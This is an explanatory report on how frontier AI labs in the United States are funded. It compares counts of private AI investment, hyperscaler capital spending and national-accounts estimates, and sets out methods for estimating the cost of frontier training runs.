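# Private AI investment in the United States and whether it can sustain frontier training costs

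## How frontier AI models are paid for

Private AI investment is the money that outside investors put into privately held AI companies by buying new shares in funding rounds. The best-known recipients in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are frontier labs, meaning they develop the most capable AI models of their day. Private AI investment excludes what publicly listed companies spend on their own AI work. When Google buys chips for its frontier lab, Google DeepMind, the purchase counts as capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets. In AI, those assets are mostly data centers and the chips inside them. The biggest capex spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle.

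Frontier models have become so expensive that private investors may not be able to keep paying for them. Judging whether they can requires first tracing the money through company accounts, because it passes through several companies before it is spent on chips, and each company reports it differently.

### What a lab buys

Most of what an AI lab buys is compute, meaning computing power or the chips that supply it. The lab uses some of it to develop models and some to run them. Research compute is all the compute used in development, including experiments, failed runs and the final training run, which is the single long computation that produces the model a lab releases. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference.

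Funding a frontier AI lab means paying for much more than the final training run, which is often all that people mean by the cost of "training a model". In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong, and their final runs came to about 23% and 12% of it, respectively. The sample is small and the estimates have wide margins of error, but the final runs were a minority of spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others.

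When use of an AI model grows tenfold, the provider's inference costs also grow roughly tenfold, whereas an extra user costs the maker of ordinary software almost nothing, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. But inference can bring in money as it runs, while a lab has to pay for research compute months before the resulting model earns anything. That delay is a large part of why labs have needed investors.

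Two units recur in any discussion of these costs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it takes. Denain and Wu turn that number into dollars like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's top speed per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice, and they assume 15% to 35% for the main part of training. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision they assume. At 25% utilization, a hypothetical training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 112 million chip-hours, or about three months on 50,000 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $225 million.

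The other unit is the H100-equivalent, which is used to add up the computing power of different chips. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compares each chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 chip is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about two thirds of an H100.

AI labs spend more on compute than on staff. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, of which 70% went to compute ($4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference). At MiniMax and Z.ai, the share was around 60%, based on their listing documents. More recent figures for Anthropic come from the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, filed in October 2026 and since amended. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that Anthropic's compute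 and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 56% of all operating costs. That share is lower than in 2025, but the expense for that one quarter was larger than Anthropic's total spending in 2025.

### Following $10 billion

If investors put $10 billion into a lab in January 2027, for example, they receive shares and the lab has $10 billion in the bank. Anyone tallying funding rounds records the full amount for 2027 immediately, even though the lab has not yet bought any chips.

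The lab then signs a contract with a cloud company, which owns data centers and rents out computing. The lab will pay $2 billion a year for five years, starting in January 2028. In return, it gets reserved chip capacity, networking and storage rather than a building, as Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) explains. The year's delay is realistic. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic arranges its compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available.

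The cloud company must buy the machines during 2027 to have them running on time. Say it spends $7 billion, of which $5 billion goes to a chipmaker and $2 billion to the building, the cooling and the power connection. It uses its own cash or borrows, since the lab has not yet paid any rent. Such high upfront spending is normal in this business. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The lab pays the $10 billion in rent from 2028 to 2032. Of that, $7 billion repays the cloud company for the hardware and the building, and $3 billion covers electricity, staff, interest and profit.

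| Where the money shows up | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | $10 billion | 2027 |
| The cloud company's capex | $7 billion | 2027 |
| The chipmaker's revenue | $5 billion | 2027 |
| The lab's compute spending | $10 billion ($2 billion a year) | 2028–2032 |

Investors put in $10 billion, which bought one set of machines and five years of running them. But adding the funding round, the lab's spending and the capex gives $27 billion of "AI investment", or $32 billion with the chipmaker's sales.

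The larger number has some justification within a single year. In 2027, the investors' $10 billion and the cloud company's $7 billion are different dollars, because the first sum sits in the lab's account while the second goes to suppliers. They overlap only later, as the lab's rent pays back the capex, so the amount of overlap depends on the period. Comparing one year's capex with the same year's lab spending is also misleading, because part of what the hyperscalers spent in 2026 went toward future capacity, such as data center leases and power contracts (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026).

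Capex also pays for much besides frontier models. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the five developers with the most AI compute together had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

Money can also move in a circle, from a cloud company to an AI developer and back. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent compute to Anthropic, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) notes that all three have also invested in it, buy its products and compete with it. If $4 billion of the hypothetical $10 billion had come from the cloud company itself, the company would get that $4 billion back as rent. Only $6 billion would have come from elsewhere, but every line of the table would be the same.

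Even a single company's commitments are hard to total. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments for future compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives at least $475 billion for cloud compute and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Both worked from the S-1, Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic left the space for its grand total blank, and its separate measures can't simply be added because they overlap, according to Global Data Center Hub.

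### Who loses if the money stops

The investors hold shares, and nobody owes them their $10 billion back. If the lab fails, they can lose all of it.

The lab itself takes a risk by committing to years of payments for computing capacity without knowing what it will earn. Anthropic owes three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity: about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and roughly $45 billion to Microsoft. But Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, under contracts that let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The risk is somewhat smaller because Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, as Sean (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, so if a data center is late, the payments for it are delayed too.

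If the invented lab stops paying after one year, the cloud company will have collected $2 billion against the $7 billion it spent, and it will have to rent the chips to someone else at the market price. It may lose little if demand is strong, but if the lab failed because demand for AI collapsed, other customers will be scarce too. Some owners of computing capacity have accepted even looser terms. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the prospectus of the rocket company SpaceX, which agreed in May 2026 to rent Anthropic computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. The deal is nominally worth more than $40 billion, but only about three months' rent is guaranteed, and Anthropic could lose the capacity just as fast.

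The chipmaker looks safest because it receives its $5 billion on delivery, but it could still lose the next order. Nvidia told its shareholders that a meaningful amount of its revenue came from a single "AI research and deployment company" renting from Nvidia's cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks the company is very likely OpenAI.

Suppliers sometimes deliberately take back risk, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one case. Anthropic wanted more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs) without paying for them up front. Investment funds and banks committed $34.5 billion in loans to a company that exists only for this deal. That company buys the machines in stages, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the lease payments to repay the loans. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, a chip company that profits as more TPU systems go into use, can take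 over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

Lenders accepted 5.75% on the largest block of debt backed by Broadcom but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without its backing, which gives some idea of how they judged the risk. The gap somewhat overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the lenders it protects are also repaid first. Some lenders did take on Anthropic's risk without a guarantor, but far more money came in once an established company agreed to bear most of the loss. Such guarantees let cautious lenders fund a young lab, but if the lab fails, its suppliers bear part of the loss.

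### Labs with a rich parent

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far rented nearly all the chips they use from other companies. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

Google and Meta buy chips, largely with money from advertising, and allot some of them to their frontier labs, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. The labs raise no funding round and sign no lease, so figures for private AI investment leave them out entirely. This omission is large, since Epoch AI's estimates give DeepMind and Meta's lab nearly half of the combined compute of four leading labs. At the end of 2025, it estimates, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million and Meta's lab 1.0 million. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab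 are rough because neither parent publishes how it divides its chips, and DeepMind's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.6 million.

A lab pays less for compute when its parent company owns the chips, because no outside cloud company adds its profit to the price. Epoch AI roughly estimates that compute costs DeepMind, which also runs mostly on Google's own chips, under $1 per H100-equivalent-hour, less than half the cloud price of Nvidia chips. If DeepMind's models disappoint, Alphabet's shareholders bear the loss, but the company can use the chips for search and advertising or rent them to cloud customers. This flexibility can also hurt the lab, which has to compete for chips with Alphabet's other uses for them, including renting them to Anthropic.

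The two kinds of lab overlap somewhat. Meta has signed deals to rent capacity from several cloud companies, and SpaceX runs its own frontier lab but also rents chips to a rival. Anthropic's listing will blur the distinction further, because money raised on the stock market doesn't count as private AI investment, even if it pays for the same chips.

### Two questions about the money

One question in judging whether private money can sustain frontier training is whether investors' money and the labs' own revenue together cover the current costs of training, the research compute behind it, and inference.

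The second question is whether the money can keep growing as fast as the costs, and for how long. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending had been rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was nearly $40 billion at an annual rate, up from $433 million in 2023. Two more years at the same pace would take it to around $640 billion a year. A lab could cover all its current bills and still be far from able to pay that much.

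## How much private money goes into AI in the United States

Published counts of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 differ, with one at $209 billion and another at $286 billion. A third published total for AI investment that year, $381 billion, is the worldwide capital expenditure of five hyperscalers. All three figures are already well out of date, since investors put more into American AI companies in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

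### The AI Index

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, up 160% from about $110 billion in 2024. By its count, American AI companies have raised $757.3 billion since 2013, 38% of it in 2025.

The data come from the company Quid. According to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2025), Quid tracks more than 8 million companies using two commercial databases, Capital IQ and Crunchbase. It identifies the AI companies by searching their descriptions and websites for keywords. "Private investment" here means private financing, such as venture capital or private equity, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

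Stanford HAI also publishes a larger total, "corporate investment", which adds mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. Corporate investment worldwide was $581.7 billion in 2025, compared with $344.7 billion for private investment. The larger total is a poor guide to what AI companies have to spend, because $214 billion of it was mergers and acquisitions, where most of the money goes to the acquired company's previous owners.

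Even the narrower measure includes much investment unrelated to frontier models. Keyword searches pick up drug developers and legal software makers that describe themselves as AI companies. The category that covers model developers, AI infrastructure, research and governance received $143.2 billion worldwide in 2025, or 42% of all private AI investment. Data management and processing received $31.6 billion, and medicine and healthcare $11.8 billion.

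According to Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type*, Quid's data cover only deals involving privately held AI companies and exclude companies' internal spending. They therefore omit what Google and Meta spend on their own AI labs.

The money is heavily concentrated in a few companies and states. Quid recorded 5,505 private financing events worldwide in 2025, and only 28 were above $1 billion, up from 15 the year before. OpenAI's $40 billion round of March 2025 equals 14% of the American total. California took $218 billion, or 76%, followed by Colorado with $19 billion and New York with $13 billion, while more than half the states got less than $100 million each. The national total therefore mostly reflects how a few companies are doing, and a delay in one lab's round can move it by tens of billions of dollars.

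China's private AI investment was $12.4 billion in 2025, so the American figure is 23 times as large. That ratio overstates the difference in resources because Quid leaves out government-backed funding. The Chinese state sets up "guidance funds" to earn a return and serve its strategic goals, and Stanford HAI cites an estimate that they put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages a little under $8 billion a year, and adding it to China's 2025 figure would still leave the United States ahead by about 14 to 1. Recent annual funding was probably well above that average, since there were few AI companies to fund in the early 2000s. In March 2025 China also announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

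The figures also exclude money raised on stock markets, including by MiniMax and Z.ai when they listed in Hong Kong, and what China's big listed technology companies invest in their own businesses. But the same rule excludes the American hyperscalers' capital spending, so correcting for it would raise both countries' totals.

### The venture capital count

PitchBook, a data company, and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade group, publish a competing count every quarter. It covers equity investments that outsiders make in startups headquartered in the United States, and includes rounds that mix equity with debt but not pure loans.

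NVCA (2026) reports that AI companies took 65.4% of the $320 billion that American startups raised in 2025, up from 50.9% in 2024. That works out to about $209 billion. NVCA's yearbook page also gives $222 billion for AI, but that would be 69% of the total, and PitchBook's later data support the lower figure.

Private investment in AI can shrink. AI startups raised $121.2 billion in 2021 but only $70.6 billion in 2023, a fall of 42%, according to the *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026). Annual funding did not pass its 2021 peak until 2025. In the first six months of 2026, AI companies raised $355.9 billion, or 86% of the $412.7 billion that went to all American startups.

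Two labs account for most of that jump. The table shows their largest rounds since the start of 2025. Valuations are for the whole company at the price of the new shares, including the money just raised.

| Lab | When | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| Anthropic | First quarter of 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
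| OpenAI | First quarter of 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |

OpenAI's $122 billion round (GamesBeat, *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records thanks to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026) was bigger than everything American AI startups raised in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, or 61% of the AI total. In the first quarter, when funding was more concentrated than in the second, five companies raised $195.6 billion (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). The other AI companies still raised $139 billion over the half-year, two thirds of what all AI startups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, raised in the whole of 2025.

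Headline amounts can overstate how much new money a lab gets. Stanford and colleagues point out that investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round, and that many of the largest rounds are paid in installments. The published valuation is also usually based on the highest price in the round, and some investors pay less.

In the first nine months of 2026, the latest period with data, American startups raised $515.8 billion, and 82.7% of it went to AI, according to Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*. AI's share comes to about $427 billion, twice the total for 2025. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026) attributes the $515.8 billion to the third-quarter PitchBook-NVCA report.

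If the first-half figures have not changed since July, only about $71 billion of that came in the third quarter, compared with an average of $178 billion in each of the previous two. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) reports that another data company, CB Insights, found a similar drop worldwide, with AI companies raising $495.5 billion over the nine months but only $103.3 billion in the third quarter. It is fairly clear that funding fell because neither big lab raised a giant round. OpenAI's $10 billion was the largest deal of the quarter, followed by $5 billion each for the data company Databricks and the AI lab Safe Superintelligence. I would not read much of a downturn into this quarter, which looks weak now but which investors would once have called enormous.

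 At $71 billion a quarter, AI startups would still raise about $283 billion a year, well above the 2025 total.

The total for private AI investment may soon fall, even if investors stay just as interested, because the biggest companies counted in it are going public. SpaceX bought the frontier lab xAI in the first quarter of 2026 and then went public, raising $75 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also filed to go public.

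Some of the money comes from the companies that sell computing power to the labs. NVCA estimates that about 30% of the AI venture capital raised in 2025 was circular in this way, which adds to the double counting between funding rounds and capex. Among deals with known investors, rounds that included corporate investors made up 82.6% of venture money in the first half of 2026. That percentage counts each full round, not just the corporate investors' share.

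### Why the two totals for 2025 differ

Quid's American total for 2025 is $77 billion higher than PitchBook's. The gap can't come only from Quid's keyword searches labeling more companies as AI, because in some states Quid's AI figure exceeds NVCA's venture total for all industries. Quid finds $218 billion of private AI investment in California, while NVCA finds $191.2 billion of venture investment there across all industries. Quid finds $19 billion of AI investment in Colorado, which NVCA ranks below Texas, the fourth-highest state with $12.8 billion. In these two states alone, Quid counted at least $33 billion that PitchBook and NVCA did not record as venture capital for any kind of company.

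Quid's extra $77 billion probably comes from large transactions rather than small companies, because Quid found more money in fewer deals. PitchBook recorded 6,827 AI deals in the United States in 2025, while Quid recorded 5,505 for the entire world.

Different definitions may explain the gap between Quid's and PitchBook's totals. Quid includes private equity, whereas PitchBook counts only venture-style deals in startups and excludes debt-only financings. A data center developer that raises billions from private equity firms could appear in Quid's total but not in PitchBook's.

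Timing may also explain some of the difference, if one data supplier counts a round in full when the company announces it and the other waits for the installments. NVCA reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Databricks and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised nearly $60 billion in total in 2025. That looks too low, because the announced rounds of $40 billion for OpenAI and $13 billion for Anthropic would leave less than $7 billion for the other three. Either PitchBook recorded less than the headline amounts or NVCA's summary is wrong, as it seems to be on the AI total. It is unclear how much of the $77 billion each cause explains.

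PitchBook's count is better for tracking the labs' funding because it is quarterly and closer to a measure of new equity. Quid's is more useful for comparing countries. Both exclude most borrowing, such as the $34.5 billion in loans financing Anthropic's Google chips.

### What the hyperscalers spend

The five hyperscalers' capital spending was larger than either count of private investment in 2025. Their annual filings show that it rose 69%, from $226 billion in 2024 to $381 billion in 2025. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, published in October 2026, gives the guidance for 2026.

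| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $83 billion | $132 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $53 billion | $91 billion | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft (year to June) | $44 billion | $65 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | up to $145 billion |
| Oracle (year to May) | $7 billion | $21 billion | not in Fortune's list |
| Total | $226 billion | $381 billion | up to $740 billion, without Oracle |

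The last column is not quite comparable with the others. Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years end around the middle of the calendar year, so their 2025 figures miss the second half of 2025, when spending was rising quickly. Microsoft's guidance also includes equipment it gets through finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases, while its 2024 and 2025 figures cover only cash purchases. Tom's Hardware puts the first four companies' combined capex for 2025 at about $410 billion, which is more than the table shows for all five. Compared with that total, $740 billion would be a rise of about 80%.

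Alphabet's filing shows about $91 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, but Stanford HAI writes that Google reported more than $150 billion. The filing is the better source. The chart that goes with Stanford HAI's claim runs to 2026, so the text may have used a forecast.

These totals are worldwide and include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But they leave out data centers built by other companies, including CoreWeave and SpaceX.

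The five companies' capex was equal to about 1.2% of US GDP (roughly $31 trillion) in 2025, up from 0.8% in 2024. The four companies' guidance for 2026 would be about 2.4%. But a substantial part of this money is spent abroad. If 70% is spent in the United States, which Epoch AI considers roughly right for the hyperscalers, the figures fall to 0.9% for 2025 and 1.7% for 2026.

Those percentages measure the spending relative to the size of the economy, not how much it adds to GDP, because many of the machines are imported and GDP subtracts imports. The later section on earlier technology bets compares the build-out with railways and telecoms by the same measure.

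### Starting from the national accounts

Another way to measure the build-out is to use official economic statistics on machines and buildings instead of company accounts. Epoch AI does this for the three largest costs of a data center: the servers, the building and the networking equipment.

For servers, it starts with the Bureau of Economic Analysis's figure for private investment in computers and related equipment. Businesses bought plenty of computers before the AI boom, so Epoch AI takes the trend in this spending as a share of GDP from 2015 to 2022 and extends it to the present. It attributes everything above the line to AI. Suppose the trend pointed to 0.5% of GDP and businesses actually spent 0.9%. In a $31 trillion economy, the extra 0.4% would be $124 billion a year. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

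Building costs are simpler to estimate because the Census Bureau's construction survey has a separate line for data centers. Epoch AI averages the monthly figures by quarter.

Networking is harder to estimate because the official series on communications equipment combines data center switches, which pass data between servers, with telecom and office equipment. Epoch AI therefore starts from the revenue of Arista, which makes switches. In the third quarter of 2025, 91% of Arista's switch revenue came from data centers, and Arista had 19% of the world market for data center switches that use Ethernet, the most common networking standard. Dividing its data center switch revenue by 19% gives a world market of about $36 billion a year. Epoch AI assigns 70% of that, or about $25 billion, to the United States and adds an estimate for InfiniBand, a rival kind of networking that Nvidia sells. It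 checks the result against sales by Broadcom, which makes chips for Ethernet switches.

The build-out's share of the economy is the sum of the three parts divided by GDP. Epoch AI concludes that growth in this spending is now a meaningful component of US GDP. Networking adds little, at $25 billion or about 0.08% of GDP.

This approach has advantages over adding up company announcements because it counts each machine once, when someone buys it, and covers only the United States. It also counts data centers regardless of who owns them, including CoreWeave's as well as Amazon's.

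The weak point in Epoch AI's estimate is the trend line. The estimate is too high if ordinary business computing has grown faster than its old trend, and too low if companies have cut back on other computers to pay for AI. Computer investment since mid-2023 has closely followed both net imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gives some reassurance. Epoch AI also makes no adjustment for prices, although a dollar buys far more computing and somewhat less construction than it did a few years ago.

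### The measures side by side

PitchBook's count comes closest to the money the labs receive, so it is the most useful measure for judging whether investors can keep funding them. Capex and the national accounts better measure how much hardware is being installed, regardless of who ultimately pays for it.

| Measure | 2025 | Latest for 2026 | What it counts | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
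| Private AI investment in the US (Quid) | $285.9 billion | Annual figure, not yet out | Private financing of AI companies, including private equity | Listed companies, capex, government funds |
| AI venture deals in the US (PitchBook) | $209.0 billion | About $427 billion, January to September | Outside equity in startups, including rounds with some debt | Pure loans, listed companies, capex |
| AI startup funding worldwide (CB Insights) | Not comparable | $495.5 billion, January to September | Funding rounds in all countries | Capex; no separate US total here |
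| Hyperscaler capex worldwide (company filings) | $381 billion, five companies | Up to $740 billion, four companies | Data centers, chips and other long-lived assets | Other data center owners; includes non-AI assets |
| US data center investment (national accounts) | About $25 billion a year for Ethernet networking alone | No figure | Above-trend computers, data center construction, networking | Research, wages, data centers abroad |

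## What it costs to train a frontier model

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University, estimates that the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million. This amortized cost covers electricity and the share of the hardware's price that the run used up. The study estimates that the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Someone, usually a cloud company, has to pay that full price before the run can begin.

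Labs rarely publish either number, so outsiders have to work them out from whatever is known about the chips.

### Pricing a training run

Cottier and colleagues start from chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran), which they work out from the run's FLOP if the lab does not disclose them. The next step is to price the hardware:

hardware cost = value per chip at the start of training × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

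A year has 8,760 hours, so the term in brackets is the number of chip-years. The 0.32 is the annual rate at which hardware loses value, mainly because newer AI chips do more for the same money. At the historical pace of improvement, a chip would keep about 72% of its value from one year to the next, a loss of 28%. The formula gives 32% because it is a straight-line approximation, but the difference is negligible for a run of a few months.

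"Value per chip" includes the chip, the rest of the server and the network that connects the servers. The rest of the server, including ordinary processors, memory and the manufacturer's markup, multiplies the price by about 1.64. The network adds another 23%.

Electricity is a separate calculation:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power × share of that power in use × data center overhead × chip-hours

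Nvidia chips draw about 75% of their server's rated power during training. Cooling and power distribution add about 10% at a hyperscaler and 25% elsewhere.

BLOOM, an openly available language model from 2022, is a good example because its developers published how many chip-hours its training took. They trained it for about four months on 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100. The table uses Cottier and colleagues' method, with round figures for the age of the chips (a year and a half), the power draw and the price of electricity.

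| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one chip with its share of server and network | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Its value after a year and a half | $30,600 × 0.617 | $18,900 |
| Chip-years in the final run | 1,161,261 ÷ 8,760 | 133 |
| Hardware cost | $18,900 × 133 × 0.32 | $804,000 |
| Energy cost | 0.75 kW × 1,161,261 hours × $0.08 | $70,000 |
| Total | | $874,000 |

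Cottier and colleagues estimate that the training run cost between $0.8 million and $0.9 million. Buying the 384 chips with their servers and network would have cost about $12 million, more than thirteen times as much. The estimate is lower because the hardware was still worth most of its price when the run ended.

### Using rental prices instead

A simpler method is to multiply the chip-hours by a cloud company's hourly price. Cottier and colleagues use the price for a three-year commitment, since big customers usually pay less than the list price. For BLOOM this gives $1.99 million, or about $1.71 per chip-hour, compared with $0.75 in the table. Across all the models in the study, rental estimates are on average about twice as high as amortized ones. The rental price also has to cover the building, the cloud company's staff and its profit, which the amortized estimate excludes.

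Only two large models had both a known cost and known computing use, so there was little to test the methods against. BLOOM's final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests the run cost about $1.2 million of a total budget of €3 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3, the training logbook records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gives $1.5 million for OPT-175B and the amortized method only $0.7 million.

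The amortized estimate was therefore too low for both models, by about a quarter for BLOOM and almost two thirds for OPT-175B. The rental estimate was too high for BLOOM and too low for OPT-175B. These models cost only a couple of million dollars each, so they are a weak test of a method for pricing runs that cost hundreds of times more. Cottier and colleagues put wide margins on their estimates. For models trained on Nvidia-type chips, the true amortized cost could be 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, so GPT-4's central estimate of $40 million means a cost that could be between $12 million and $160 million.

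The amortized method of estimating a frontier model's training cost makes sense for Google, which owns its chips, and for anyone asking what a training run costs the economy. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing and use investors' money to pay for it, so the rental price is a better guide to whether that money will last.

### How fast the cost has grown

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a June 2024 summary by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, reported that the amortized cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. A model counts as "frontier" if it was among the ten that had used the most training compute when it came out. A later version of the paper drops a few models, leaving 41, and finds the same rate. Costs estimated from rental prices grew at nearly the same rate, about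 2.5 times a year, so the choice of method affects the trend much less than the estimated cost of any one model.

Google's chips have a larger effect on the estimated growth in training costs. Google had rented out its TPUs but never sold them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate a purchase price. They used a midpoint between the likely manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. Without the models trained on TPUs, the growth estimate rises to about 3 times a year.

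They also projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The arithmetic is easy to repeat. From GPT-4's release to the start of 2027 is about 3.8 years, and 2.4 multiplied by itself 3.8 times is about 28, which turns $40 million into $1.1 billion. The ends of the 95% interval give about $560 million and $2.9 billion. (That range reflects only the uncertainty in the growth rate, and GPT-4's own cost is uncertain too.)

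The models in the study all came out before 2024, so the trend predates most of the spending boom. Extending it is difficult because the leading labs now publish so little. Epoch AI, which maintains the database of models the study used, has only limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models since early 2025, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

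Company spending provides a rougher check. The trend would put the most expensive run at about $190 million by the end of 2024, or nearly $400 million at rental prices. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent around $500 million that year on the final runs of all its released models combined, which fits the trend reasonably well. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, but all of OpenAI's final runs combined seem to have cost about half that.

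### Experiments and staff

Developing a model takes far more computing than the final run. Cottier and colleagues looked for evidence of how much more:

- OpenAI trained smaller versions of GPT-3, which took at least 14% of the compute.
- BLOOM's smaller versions took about 63%.
- The OPT-175B team put its total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- Across Meta's AI infrastructure, one estimate had one unit of experiments for every two of training.

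One estimate puts the total compute used to develop a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run, with a median of 2.2. For GPT-4, the median raises the hardware cost from around $40 million to $90 million.

Development costs also include staff pay. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors listed on each model's paper, guessed how much of their time they had given (typically about 20%) and multiplied by typical pay of $330,000 a year, including shares. For the four models they studied this way, staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost and hardware 47% to 64%. If the $90 million for GPT-4's hardware was 47% to 64% of its total, developing the model cost about $140 million to $190 million. This excludes the data center building and any payments for training data.

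At the median multiple of 2.2, the final run would be about 45% of the compute that went into a model. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is only about 10%. The estimates differ partly because Cottier and colleagues tried to count the work behind one model, while Denain and Wu included everything the company ran, such as basic research and models it never released. Most of the evidence for the 2.2 multiple also comes from models of 2020 to 2022, and labs may have changed how they work since then. It is hard to say how much of the difference each factor explains.

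For funding purposes the company-wide figure is the relevant one, because investors pay for the failed experiments too. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
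| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Counted under staff | 27% | 15% |

Research compute is the largest item at all three. Inference spending varies much more because it depends on how many people use the models. Z.ai had only $27 million of revenue in those six months and spent $9 million on inference.

Staff account for a smaller share of total spending at MiniMax and Z.ai than in Cottier and colleagues' study, but much of the difference arises because the two companies' totals include inference and other costs. Staff make up 25% of combined spending on staff and research compute at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, just below the study's range.

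### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend on compute

OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. This is plausible given how much hardware it was using. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of around 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. Assuming steady percentage growth, that averages about 900,000 over the year, or 7.9 billion chip-hours, so $16 billion comes to about $2 per chip-hour.

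Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in the same year, of which $4.1 billion, or 60%, went to research and $2.7 billion to inference. The research figure is the reported cost of training its models. The inference figure is inferred from Anthropic's finances. The company reportedly expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving its customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Some of that cost may have been for things other than computing, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

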